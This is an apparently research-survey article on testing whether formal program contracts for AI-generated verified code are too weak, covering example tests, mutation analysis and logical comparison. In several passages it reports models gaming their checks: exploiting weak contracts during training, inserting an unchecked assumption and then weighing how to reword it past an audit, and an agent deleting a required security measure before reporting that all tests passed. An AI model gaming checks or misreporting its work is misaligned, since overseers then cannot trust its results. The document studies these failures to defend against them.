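Tan studied the case where the contract is fixed. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received an English task, a Dafny contract and an empty method body, and had to write the code and proof. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems, through the vericoding benchmark.

A program that the verifier accepted received a reward of 1.0, and one that compiled but failed verification received 0.1. Programs that altered a `requires` or `ensures` clause or used `assume false` received 0. During training, the average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

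The 0.581 includes partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification, so the pass rate lies between 53.4%, if every failed program compiled, and 58.1%, if none did. That is still a very large improvement for a small model, and Tan looked at the programs to find out where it came from.

In a task about packing cowbells into boxes, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the trained model's entire method body was `result := 0`. In a task about the usable area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a function defined in the prompt, and the model just called that function. The logged answers also became short and repetitive as training went on.

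Tan groups both under "specification hacking", but they have different consequences. The cowbell program is wrong but satisfies its contract anyway. The farm program gives users the correct area as long as the formula in the contract is correct, although calling the function defeats the purpose of the exercise, which was to learn to write verified algorithms.

The diagnosis is based on the five validation prompts whose answers Tan's system logged at each checkpoint. Those answers show that the model exploited weak contracts, but not how much of the 0.581 this explains.

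There is a reason to expect such tasks to have a large influence on training. With GRPO, a group teaches the model nothing if all its answers get the same score. If each of K answers succeeds with probability p and only acceptance counts, the chance of a useful group is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

With Tan's groups of eight answers, a task that the model solves 30% of the time gives a useful group 94% of the time, but one that it solves 1% of the time does so only 8% of the time. A faithful contract may make a task almost impossible for a small model, while a weak one makes it easy enough to give useful groups often. Weakly specified tasks can therefore supply much of the training signal even when they are a minority.

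Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of accepted programs that either alter the contract or use a forbidden command. `result := 0` does neither, so it counts as a strict success, as does the call to the farm function. The hack rate could be zero even if every accepted program returned a constant.

### Filtering out tasks with weak contracts

To remove the weak contracts themselves, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark from 0 to 3 on three scales: difficulty, faithfulness to the English description, and how much of the solution the contract reveals. A filter based on these ratings kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS. The other 481 APPS tasks may not all have had weak contracts, because the filter also removed easy tasks and those that gave away the answer. The filtering rule, as printed, has two thresholds for faithfulness and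 none for revealing the solution, apparently by mistake.

On the filtered tasks, the same kind of training raised the validation reward from 0.003 to 0.247 before it fell to 0.097. Tan considers the lower scores a more accurate measure. Harder tasks with good contracts would probably also produce lower scores, so these scores don't show how much of the earlier improvement came from exploitation.

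A later run with a 30-billion-parameter model and up to four attempts per task solved 31.1% of the filtered validation tasks. The thesis presents this as a rise from 9.7%, but that figure is the smaller model's final reward of 0.097, which includes partial credit for code that compiles. Tan acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of allowing several attempts, because the model and the reward also changed.

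Filtering at least addresses the right problem, because it compares each contract with the task description, but the comparison relies on another model's judgement. If Claude doesn't notice that a contract omits a condition, the contract stays in the training set, and the model being trained has many chances to produce code that violates the missing condition and still passes verification.

### Freezing the contract

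*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on preventing the model from changing the contract. The model works with a live verifier for up to 20 turns. An audit extracts the contract from each submission, compares it clause by clause with the original, and checks for `assume` and similar commands.

The score of a submission is

$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{contract altered}] - 3\cdot[\text{proof bypassed}] + 2\cdot[\text{verified honestly}],$$

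where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ω is a weighted share, between 0 and 1, of the proof obligations that the submission meets. An honest, complete solution therefore scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. A program that passes verification only because the model weakened the contract scores at most 0, and one that bypasses the proof scores at most −2.

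The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, using the original contract. This prevents a subtler form of weakening, in which the model earns partial credit by adding easy obligations of its own, such as a loop invariant that is always true.

Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the failure rate fell to almost zero during training. Its success rate at writing code and proofs for unseen DafnyBench tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. When the reward counted only complete success, under the same audit, the model reached 71.0%.

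In one episode, the model worked out that the contract was impossible to satisfy and inserted an unchecked assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. The audit caught the assumption, and in the next turn the model considered whether different wording would get past the check. Selection for weak contracts doesn't require intent, but a capable model may also look for loopholes deliberately, so a fixed list of forbidden commands is a fragile defence.

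An audit of this kind preserves the contract as written, including its omissions. If the contract requires only `result >= 0`, a model can write a program that returns 0 and still receive the full bonus. *VeriEquivBench*'s results suggest that some DafnyBench contracts are too weak, so the 93.5% can't be read as the share of programs that behave as intended.

In a further experiment by Ma and colleagues, the model is given real issues from Python projects. For each issue, it has to write a verified program that captures the required behaviour and a patch that fixes the project itself. Hidden tests, which are separate from the contract, then check the patch. After training, 88.1% of the verified programs succeeded, but only 72.5% of the patches resolved their issue. The gap doesn't directly measure weak contracts, because the verifier doesn't check the patch. It does show that success against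 the contract and success at the task can differ widely even without tampering.

### Checking a task before a model attempts it

If training can exploit any fault in a task, it makes sense to look for faults before training. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) does this for tasks whose description and tests contradict each other. Coding agents often cheat on such tasks. In one case, an agent passed a corrupted test by removing a security measure that the description required it to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

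*SpecGuard* has a model turn the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests. It formalises the tests separately and connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no program f can satisfy both:

$$\neg \exists f.\; \mathrm{Spec}(f) \land \mathrm{Test}(f).$$

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system produced such a proof for 51.1% of programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. It wrongly reported a conflict for 6.0% of the uncorrupted versions. The proof covers only the two formalisations, which may not match the original task. A manual audit found that 52 of 60 proofs reflected the task faithfully.

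This check wouldn't find the cowbell contract, because `result >= 0` doesn't contradict a description that asks for the size of a box. To find a weak contract, a tool has to show that some program, such as one that always returns 0, meets the contract but not the description. It could search for such programs before training starts, instead of leaving reinforcement learning to find them. The tool would still need a formal version of the description, and if a model wrote that too, the tool would miss any requirement that both the contract and the formal description left out.

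## Running a contract against examples

Testing a contract against examples with known answers does not require formalising the whole task. The maximum of [3, 1, 2] is 3, so a correct contract for `Max` accepts 3 for that list and rejects every other number. Most people can check such an example at a glance, but not a contract.

Let T⁺ be a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a right answer for the input x, and T⁻ a set of pairs in which y is a wrong one. A postcondition Q then has two scores:

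$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T^+ : Q(x,y)\}|}{|T^+|}, \qquad \text{rejection rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in T^- : \neg Q(x,y)\}|}{|T^-|}.$$

If the examples are right, an acceptance rate below 100% proves that the postcondition is too strong, and a rejection rate below 100% proves that it is too weak. Both rates are necessary because the postcondition "true" has a 100% acceptance rate and "false" has a 100% rejection rate, whatever the examples are. Preconditions can be tested the same way, with valid and invalid inputs instead of input-output pairs.

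For the list [3, 1, 2], three versions of the `Max` contract give these verdicts:

| Result | Full contract | Without `r in s` | Only `r in s` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 4 (wrong) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The pair ([3, 1, 2], 4) exposes the missing membership clause. If the only wrong results in a test suite were 0, 1 and 2, the contract would reject 100% of them even without that clause. The rejection rate therefore depends on which wrong results the suite includes as well as on the contract.

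### Compiling the postcondition into a program

A contract is a logical statement, so testing it on an example requires a way to evaluate it. The most direct way is to translate the postcondition into code that returns true or false. The first clause of `Max` becomes a loop that looks for an element larger than `r`, and `r in s` becomes a search through the list.

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built a tool called Post2Exe that does this for Verus, and used it to check the reference contracts for their 1,006 competition problems. For each problem, they run a trusted solution on valid inputs to get the right outputs. They then collect up to ten times as many wrong outputs, mostly by running faulty versions of the solution, and run the compiled postcondition on them. Any wrong output it accepts reveals a gap in the contract.

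A loop needs a first and a last value, so it can't check an unbounded quantifier. For example, "there is a whole number k such that year = 4k" sets no limits on k, and for 2023 a search for k would never end. Sometimes the contract's author can add limits, as in this example, where k can't exceed the year. Post2Exe doesn't convert postconditions with unbounded quantifiers, so people have to review them instead.

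Post2Exe converted 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and found 60 that were too weak. Manual review of the other 152 found 13 more. At least two experts review each problem in the benchmark, so careful readers had missed most of the 60 that the tool found. The tool is least useful for hard problems, where contracts tend to be more complex. It failed to convert 5.3% of the contracts for easy LeetCode problems and 18.0% of those for hard ones.

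One of the 60 was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The contract set conditions for positions of −1 and for positions of 0 or more, but it did not rule out other negative numbers, so it accepted [−9, −8] for a number that was in the list.

Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on the same problem when it had to write the contract, code and proof. Its binary search was correct, but its only postcondition was that the result has length 2. Verus accepted the program and the code passed every test, so only checking the contract could reveal the weak postcondition. GPT-5.5 wrote a much fuller contract, but Verus rejected its proof.

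When asked to write only the contract, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 57.2% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.7 on 27.2%, although both wrote correct ordinary code for more than 95%. These scores partly measure familiarity with Verus, since syntax errors made up 72% of GPT-5.5's failures. That leaves about 12% of problems where GPT-5.5's contract parsed but had the wrong content. By the same calculation, the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is about 37%.

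### Letting the verifier evaluate the example

The verifier can also evaluate a contract on an example, and it can handle quantifiers that don't compile. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed this for Dafny. A script replaces the method's body with one statement that fixes the input and another that assigns the output:

```dafny
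method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= r
{
  assume {:axiom} s == [3, 1, 2];
  r := 4;
}
```

The `assume` is harmless here because it only sets up the example. If Dafny verifies this method, the contract accepts 4 as the maximum of [3, 1, 2]. Restoring `r in s` makes the proof fail.

Lahiri first checks that the contract holds for the correct outputs. The script then changes each output in up to five ways, such as adding a small random number or dropping an array element, and counts how many changed outputs make the proof fail.

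In one task, the method had to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4's contract required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no duplicates, so it rejected [6] but accepted the incomplete answers [4] and [5]. Its rejection rate was 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it strong. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` in one clause would have required the result to contain all the shared elements.

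The script could handle 64 of 153 contracts. With a few exceptions, contracts that reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. One exception, a contract for the largest difference between two elements, required only that no difference exceed the result, which is the same fault as `Max` without its membership clause. The method also found errors in the examples, such as 25 given as the cube of 5, so a failed acceptance test doesn't always mean the contract is wrong.

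The method's weak point is that it counts a failed proof as a rejection. Dafny sometimes fails to prove true statements, so the method can make a contract look stronger than it is. Lahiri replies that Dafny has already proved the same contract for the right output, and that changing one value should rarely make the proof much harder. This is plausible, but Lahiri offers it as a conjecture. Dafny also fails to prove some correct contracts even for the right output. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the solver has to consider every possible divisor up to 96.

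### Assertions in client code

A third approach is to write code that calls the method and asserts what the answer should be:

```dafny
method TestMax() {
  var r := Max([3, 1, 2]);
  assert r == 3;
}
```

Dafny checks the assertion without running anything, using only the contract of `Max`. The full contract implies that r is 3, although Dafny may need an extra assertion as a hint. Without `r in s`, the contract implies only that r is at least 3, so the proof fails.

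This test needs no wrong answers. The assertion follows from the contract only if

$$\forall r:\; Q([3,1,2],\, r) \Rightarrow r = 3,$$

so a single right answer tests the contract against every possible wrong result for that list. The call also tests the precondition, because Dafny has to prove that the contract admits [3, 1, 2]. A failed proof is safer here than in Lahiri's method, since it leads somebody to inspect a contract that may be fine instead of trusting one that is too weak.

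Lahiri considered a similar check but decided against it because it gives no partial credit and fails a correct contract when a task has several right answers. For example, a task that asks for shared elements could return [4, 5] or [5, 4]. A simple solution to the second problem is to accept any right answer, as *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* does in its tests for 110 Dafny programs. When binary search looks for 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6], the test asserts that the index is 1 or 2.

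Those programs also come with negative tests, which Dafny should fail to prove. One test for the same search asserts that the index is 1. If Dafny proves this, the contract is too strong, because the task also permits 2. Another test calls the search on an unsorted array, which the precondition should forbid.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced contracts and proof aids that passed both the verifier and the ordinary tests for 108 of the 110 programs within eight attempts. In 7 of the 165 failed Claude attempts that the researchers examined, Dafny had accepted the method's body and only the tests failed, because a postcondition was weak or missing. Four final contracts differed from the experts' versions, and negative tests led to corrections of all four. These are good results, but the researchers had themselves refined the tests for most of the programs and already had correct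 code and contracts to work from.

In a larger program, the other methods act as client code. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Local Success Does Not Compose* to build DafnyComp, a benchmark of 300 programs. Each program is a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. The model receives the code without its contracts and has to write them. If one postcondition is too weak to establish the next function's precondition, verification fails.

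The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the programs within eight attempts. That score is from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also reflects problems other than weak contracts. Xu and colleagues attributed only 39.2% of the failures to fragile specifications, a category that includes contracts that are too strong. Success doesn't guarantee a good contract either, because the model writes both the caller and the function it calls.

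### Tests from programming contests

Contest websites have large collections of examples with reliable answers. *Verus-SpecGym* takes 581 problems from Codeforces and has an agent write a precondition and postcondition for each. The tests cover valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong outputs, and a contract has to pass every test.

Many of the tests come from "hacks", which are inputs a contestant can submit to break another contestant's program after it has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, the precondition should reject it. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. Because the program had already passed the official tests, its wrong answers are often more subtle than a random change to a right answer.

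To evaluate a test, the system first uses Verus to try to prove that the contract accepts the example, and then to try to prove that the contract rejects it. If both proofs fail, the system compiles the contract and runs it, so it never treats a failed proof as an answer. This avoids the weakness in Lahiri's method. The compiler can handle quantifiers only if they have explicit bounds. This restriction seems tolerable, because for at least 86% of the problems, at least one model wrote a contract that compiled and passed every test.

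*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids compilation by having models write contracts as Python functions. The benchmark has 2,494 LeetCode problems and 500 issues from real Python projects. For the LeetCode problems, the wrong outputs come from faulty solutions written by three language models. For the project issues, the contract must accept the program's behaviour after a bug fix and reject its behaviour before the fix.

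| Contracts | Model | Accept every right example | Also reject every wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus, Codeforces | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Python, LeetCode | GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 47.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 46.2% |
| Python, project issues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.4% | 20.2% |

Newer models would probably score higher, but the gap between the last two columns is more informative than the scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's score drops 19 percentage points when contracts must also reject the wrong examples, and the scores of the two models on LeetCode problems drop 35 and 42. The drop in the Codeforces test may be partly because agents see three sample tests that the contract should accept, and a contract that is too weak accepts all three.

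On the project issues, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's contracts rejected the faulty behaviour in 57.2% of cases but accepted the correct behaviour in only 37.4%. Chen and colleagues found that many contracts were too restrictive or contained references to parts of the project that could not be resolved, so the rejection rate doesn't mean that the contracts were good at catching bugs.

Models often fail to write a correct contract for a problem they can solve. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty contracts for 187 Codeforces problems that have one right answer per input and for which ordinary coding results were available. It solved 153 of those problems in Python. When it checked its own contracts, it marked 49 of 191 faulty ones as correct.

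### Random testing of Lean specifications

Property-based testing replaces hand-picked examples with large numbers of generated ones. The programmer states a property, and a tool searches for inputs that violate it. For `Max`, the tool could generate short lists and candidate results, and look for a result that the contract accepts but a trusted program doesn't return. If the contract lacked `r in s`, the tool would soon find a pair such as ([−3, −1, −2], 0).

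Feng and Sergey (2026) applied property-based testing to Lean specifications and flagged underspecification in about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in well-known benchmarks for verified code generation. Their post on the blog *Proofs and Intuitions*, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, recommends the technique as a lightweight alternative to Lahiri's method of proving a specification correct on selected inputs.

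The 10% is close to the 7% that Post2Exe found with a different method in a different language. In both cases, people had written or reviewed the specifications, aiming to make them complete.

### What a set of examples can miss

A finite set of examples can miss a rare error. The leap-year contract that checks only for divisibility by 4 is wrong about three years in every 400. If somebody tests it on n years chosen at random, the chance of missing all three is

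$$\left(\frac{397}{400}\right)^n,$$

which is still 47% for 100 years. Testing 1900 exposes the error immediately, but only a person who remembers the century rule would think of it. In the Codeforces experiment, additional tests found fewer and fewer new failures. That could mean that few faulty contracts were left, or that more tests of the same kind kept finding the same faults. Wang and colleagues measured what example suites miss by comparing contracts logically.

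Wrong answers can also be too easy to reject. If every wrong result for a sorting method is out of order, a contract that requires only ascending order gets a perfect score. Outputs from nearly correct programs make the test harder. These programs can come from contestants, models or small deliberate changes to the code (mutants), but their outputs cover only mistakes that a person or tool has made.

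When a task has several right answers, it can be hard to tell whether an output is wrong. Changing [4, 5] to [5, 4] produces another right answer to the shared-elements task, so a contract should not be penalized for accepting it. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the September 2026 version of VeriContest includes 61 problems whose outputs need a problem-specific judge, and these problems have no test suites.

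The most serious problem arises when the same model writes the contract and the examples. A model that misreads the tournament task as counting match outcomes will give 4 as the answer for three players. Its contract, code and examples will then agree, so the contract will have perfect acceptance and rejection rates. Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting models propose inputs while LeetCode's judge supplies the right outputs. Outside a benchmark there is usually no such judge, but the person who asked for the program can work out a few answers by hand. Those answers provide information about the intent that didn't come from the model, which matters because, as Lahiri notes, no algorithm can guarantee that a contract matches an informal intent.

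## Changing the code or the contract to see whether verification notices

Mutation analysis tests a contract with deliberately damaged programs instead of worked examples. A tool makes one small change to a program that the verifier accepts, then runs the verifier on this mutant with the same contract. If the mutant gives different results and still verifies, the contract permits both behaviours and may be too weak.

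Programmers have long used mutants to find out whether a test suite would catch mistakes. Here the contract takes the place of the test suite, and its mutation score is

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that no longer verify}}{\text{mutants on which the verifier reaches a verdict}}.$$

Deleting the `if` statement from the loop in `Max` makes it return the first element. Changing `>` to `<` makes it return the minimum, and adding `r := r + 1` after the loop makes it return the maximum plus one. The three versions of the contract permit or forbid these results as follows:

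| Mutant returns | Full contract | Without `r in s` | Only `r in s` |
|---|---|---|---|
| First element | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Minimum | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Maximum plus one | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Score | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Each verdict covers every input, which is an advantage over testing with examples. A test on the list [3, 1, 2] can't expose the mutant that returns the first element, because 3 is also the maximum. A proof would also have to cover [1, 3], where the mutant returns 1 instead of 3.

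### MutDafny

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automated this for Dafny with 40 kinds of change. Thirty of them, such as replacing a comparison operator or deleting a statement, come from mutation tools for other languages. To find the other ten, the researchers read 1,475 commits that looked like bug fixes in Dafny projects and turned common fixes back into mistakes, such as swapping two arguments in a call.

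The tool made 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, about 150 per program. The score leaves out invalid mutants and those on which Dafny timed out. Programs scored 82% on average, but the score for all mutants pooled together was 72%, because programs with more mutants tended to score lower.

These scores don't mean that 18% or 28% of the contracts are weak. Amaral and colleagues inspected 284 surviving mutants from 24 randomly chosen files, all in methods with a postcondition. Of these, 77 exposed weaknesses in only five contracts, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and 50 remained unclear. The inspection took one person eight hours, and running the tool took an average of 22 minutes per program.

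Four of the five contracts came from a collection of model-written programs. In one, the method should add up the common divisors of two numbers, but the postcondition requires only that no common divisor exceeds the sum. A program that leaves out some of the divisors can therefore verify. The other three are for methods that compare two arrays, and they permit an empty result even when some elements should be in it. The fifth contract, from a public repository, is for inserting a value into a search tree. It requires the result to be a valid tree but doesn't require the tree to contain the new value.

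More recent models did better on the four model-written cases. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* includes the same tasks and reports no such weakness in its contracts. It also argues that ordinary tests are easier to use because nobody has to design suitable mutants.

### Mutants that behave like the original

Changing `>` to `>=` in `Max` has no effect on the result, because the only difference is that the loop also replaces `r` when the new value is equal. No correct contract for the result can reject this mutant, so adding it to the example lowers the full contract's score to 3 of 4. Programmers call such a mutant equivalent. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so a score below 100% doesn't prove that a contract is weak.

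A tool can still settle many cases by searching for an input on which the mutant and the original give different results. Silva and colleagues do this for the mutants that survive MutDafny. If they find such an input, the contract permits more than one output for it.

Their work also exposed the opposite problem, in which a weak contract gets a perfect score, with no surviving mutants, because MutDafny doesn't introduce the mistakes that the contract would allow. They examined methods for which the tool had found no survivor, identified behaviour that the contracts left unspecified, and designed nine further kinds of change to exploit it. Some of these alter the contents or order of a collection.

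### Proofs that fail for the wrong reason

A mutant can also fail verification even when the contract permits its results. Suppose `Max`'s contract requires only `r in s`, but the loop still has the invariant that no earlier element exceeds `r`. The mutants that return the first element and the minimum satisfy the contract but break the invariant, so Dafny reports errors. The measured score rises from 1 of 3 to 3 of 3, even though the contract is as weak as before and callers can't rely on the invariant.

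Dafny can reject even a harmless change. If the loop starts at `i := 0`, it compares the first element with itself and still returns the same maximum. Dafny rejects this mutant because the invariant `1 <= i` is false on entry to the loop.

The score in FormalBench, a benchmark of Java methods, counts every failed verification as a detection, including timeouts, which MutDafny excludes. Misu and colleagues examined the detections across 55 contracts and found that only 27% came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Timeouts accounted for 32% and other failures in the changed code for 40%.

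For the method that swaps a letter's case, an empty contract scores 0.09 on FormalBench's measure, and the flawed contract described earlier scores 0.36. An exact postcondition scores 0.94 rather than 1 because two of the 33 mutants are equivalent to the original.

The measure nonetheless ranks contracts well. Its correlation with human ratings of completeness on the 55 contracts was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for Misu and colleagues' measure. The inflation matters more when a system sets a minimum score or has to identify which clause to repair. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because FormalBench scores only contracts that verified. CodeLlama-34B, for example, scored 100% with a success rate of 0.1%.

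One remedy is to run the mutants instead of verifying them and test the contract on their wrong answers, as Post2Exe does with faulty solutions. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) keeps a mutant's answer only if it differs from the original program's answer on the same input. This avoids the problem of broken invariants and excludes equivalent mutants, but it tests the contract only on the inputs that were run.

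### Changing the contract

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*, leave the code alone and change the contract. If the same code also meets a stronger contract, the original contract said less than it could have. Suppose a method returns the larger of two integers a and b, but the postcondition is

```dafny
  ensures r >= a || r >= b
```

The postcondition also permits the smaller number. Changing its `||` ("or") to `&&` ("and") makes it stronger, and the correct code still verifies. A developer who sees this stronger version can decide whether the weaker wording was deliberate.

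A weaker postcondition provides no information, because code that meets the original also meets the weaker one. IronSpec therefore discards a changed postcondition if Dafny can prove that the original implies it. It also discards changes that make the contract vacuous, then tries to verify the whole program with each remaining version. It shows the developer only the strongest versions that pass. For preconditions, IronSpec looks for weaker conditions instead, because allowing more inputs makes the contract stronger.

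Goldweber and colleagues chose to change contracts rather than code because contracts are usually shorter, which means fewer mutants. A verifier can also often decide which of two contracts is stronger, whereas comparing two programs is harder.

Changing one operator in a contract rarely supplies a missing clause. If `Max` lacks `r in s`, no single operator change to the remaining clause produces it, but a code mutant that returns the maximum plus one still verifies, which exposes the gap. A correct, stronger contract can also fail to verify because the proof lacks an invariant. For example, changing `==>` to `<==>` repairs the shared-elements contract but also requires another loop invariant, according to Amaral and colleagues. Failed proofs therefore cause code mutation to overstate a contract's strength and contract mutation to miss weaknesses.

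IronSpec combines mutation with two other methods. A sanity check of the contract flags, for example, postconditions that don't depend on any input, such as a sorting postcondition that only requires ascending order. Developers can also write small proofs that the contract accepts or rejects particular values. When such a proof fails, they try to prove the opposite, which can confirm a fault.

Goldweber and colleagues applied the framework to 14 human-written Dafny specifications, six of them from open-source verified systems. They found ten faults in those six systems, which the developers confirmed. Mutation gave the first hint of a fault in two of the systems. In one, a verified file server, the surviving versions showed that two operations could always return an error and still meet their contracts, a gap the developers already knew about.

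Across all 14 specifications, 61 changed versions survived, and the researchers judged 13 to be false alarms because the original contract was weaker on purpose. That ratio is much better than in MutDafny's inspection, although many of IronSpec's survivors came from contracts with deliberately inserted faults. Small examples took seconds to run, but one part of a large system's specification took more than three hours on 21 servers, because checking each remaining version meant verifying the whole system again.

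### SpecGen and SpecSyn

Mutation can also weaken contracts if a system uses it to get them accepted. *SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has a model write a Java contract and revise it in response to the verifier's errors. If the contract still fails, the tool tries variants with different operators until every remaining clause verifies. It prefers variants with few changes, and drops a clause if none of its variants verifies.

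With GPT-3.5, this produced accepted contracts for 279 of 385 programs, compared with 218 when the model revised its contracts without mutation. But one permitted change replaces `<==>` with `==>`. If the correct clause for the shared-elements task failed because of a missing invariant, this change would turn it into the weak clause that permits an empty result, which the verifier would accept and the experiment would count as a success.

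*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, uses mutants to strengthen contracts. It generates contracts for C programs, changes the code, and checks which mutants still verify. If a contract rejects fewer than three quarters of the mutants, the tool gives the model one that survived, and the model identifies how it differs from the original and proposes a clause to rule it out. This repeats for up to five rounds. To remove equivalent mutants, the tool compiles each one and discards any whose binary is identical to the original's.

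On 50 C programs, SpecSyn with GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the clauses that experts had written. Removing the refinement stage reduced this to 63.3% and reduced the share of generated clauses that were correct from 96.7% to 85.3%. The drop in correctness is surprising because the stage is meant to strengthen specifications. The paper partly attributes the stage's effect on correctness to repairs guided by the verifier, so mutants may not account for the whole difference.

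A more practical test is whether the contracts help prove separately stated properties. SpecSyn's contracts were strong enough to prove 1,022 of 1,421 such properties, compared with 883 for OpenAI's Codex agent using the same model. SpecSyn needed about 350 verifier calls and two hours per file.

Readers barely noticed the difference in strength. Seventeen students rated contracts for 14 functions on how well they captured the intended behaviour. On average, SpecSyn's contracts scored 4.07 out of 5, the experts' 3.95 and those from SpecGen's method 3.92. The differences were not statistically significant, yet SpecGen's method with GPT-5 had recovered only 60.2% of the expert clauses on the full set. The sample was small and included only functions that every tool could handle, but the ratings suggest that people can easily overlook what a contract leaves out.

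### Mutation scores as filters and rewards

Several projects in 2026 used mutation to decide which contracts to keep. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues with machine-checked proofs, releases a contract only if it rejects at least 80% of the mutants of the reference solution. In the Lean version, the contracts rejected 8,613 of 8,637 mutants. The paper describes the threshold as a limit on how loose a contract may be, not a measure of correctness. For issues from the SWE-bench Verified collection, the contract must also reject the code from before the bug fix. The contracts rejected all 1,709 of these earlier versions, which are especially useful as mutants because they contain mistakes that programmers actually made.

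*P³* (2026) checks the quality of Lean contracts partly by the share of mutants they reject. The reference programs are in languages such as Python and Rust, so the system runs their mutants and translates the inputs and outputs into Lean. A language model separately reviews each contract for vacuity and relevance.

Running the verifier on every mutant would take a lot of compute in reinforcement learning. At MutDafny's average of 150 mutants per program, scoring a group of eight answers to a single task would take about 1,200 verifier runs. Huang and colleagues avoid this in their reward for rejecting wrong answers by running the contract as compiled code, so the verifier only has to check the original program.

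### Perfect scores for wrong contracts

All these scores treat the original program as correct. The contract that copies the faulty leap-year code gets a perfect score because it rejects every mutant that changes a result. One of those mutants could be the program with the century rule restored, and rejecting it would count as a success.

Changing the contract doesn't expose this error either, because no stronger contract fits the same code. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that their tool may find no survivors when the code and contract share a bug. If a weak contract accepts both the faulty program and a corrected mutant, a system that asks the model for clauses to rule out surviving mutants may ask it to forbid the correction.

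Mutants can help against mirroring when a correct solution is already available. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) selects assertions about a correct program partly by how many mutants each one rejects. It then inserts the accepted assertions into the mutants and trains a model on the result, which combines buggy code with assertions that describe what the code should have done.

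## Comparing a contract with a reference by logical implication

Examples and mutants test only some of the ways a contract can be wrong. If a task comes with a reference contract, a verifier can compare the generated contract with it for every input and output at once. *Re:Form* used such comparisons to reward strong contracts during training. The usefulness of these comparisons depends on how much the verifier can prove and whether the reference is right.

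### Four implications

Let (P, Q) be the generated contract and (P₀, Q₀) the reference. Wang and colleagues ask Verus to prove four implications between them:

| Implication | If it holds, the generated contract |
|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | admits every input that the reference admits |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | allows no output that the reference forbids |
| P ⇒ P₀ | admits no input that the reference excludes |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | forbids no output that the reference allows |

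If P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀, the generated contract is at least as strong as the reference, and Wang and colleagues call it "sound". If P ⇒ P₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q, it is at most as strong, and they call it "complete". If all four implications hold, the contracts are equivalent.

Suppose the reference is the full contract for `Max` and a model has left out `r in s`. Both preconditions are `|s| > 0`, so they imply each other. Q₀ ⇒ Q also holds, because removing a clause can't forbid any new outputs. In Dafny, the remaining implication, Q ⇒ Q₀, would be a lemma:

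```dafny
lemma GeneratedImpliesReference(s: seq<int>, r: int)
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= r
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= r
  ensures r in s
{ }
```

Dafny can't prove this lemma because it is false. For the list [1, 2], the output 9 is at least as large as every element but isn't in the list, so the generated contract allows it and the reference forbids it. The generated contract is therefore strictly weaker. If the model had also written `requires |s| > 1`, P₀ ⇒ P would fail too, because the reference accepts the list [5].

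### Comparing only on admitted inputs

The earlier comparison of `Max` with a more generous contract showed why postconditions should be compared only on admitted inputs. The same problem can arise when both preconditions are identical. Suppose a model keeps the precondition `|s| > 0` but replaces `r in s` with `|s| > 0 ==> r in s`. The two clauses are equivalent for non-empty lists, which are the only inputs either contract admits. But for the empty list, the generated postcondition allows any result and the reference allows none, so Q ⇒ Q₀ is false. Fischer and Snelting avoid this false alarm by comparing postconditions only on inputs that satisfy P₀.

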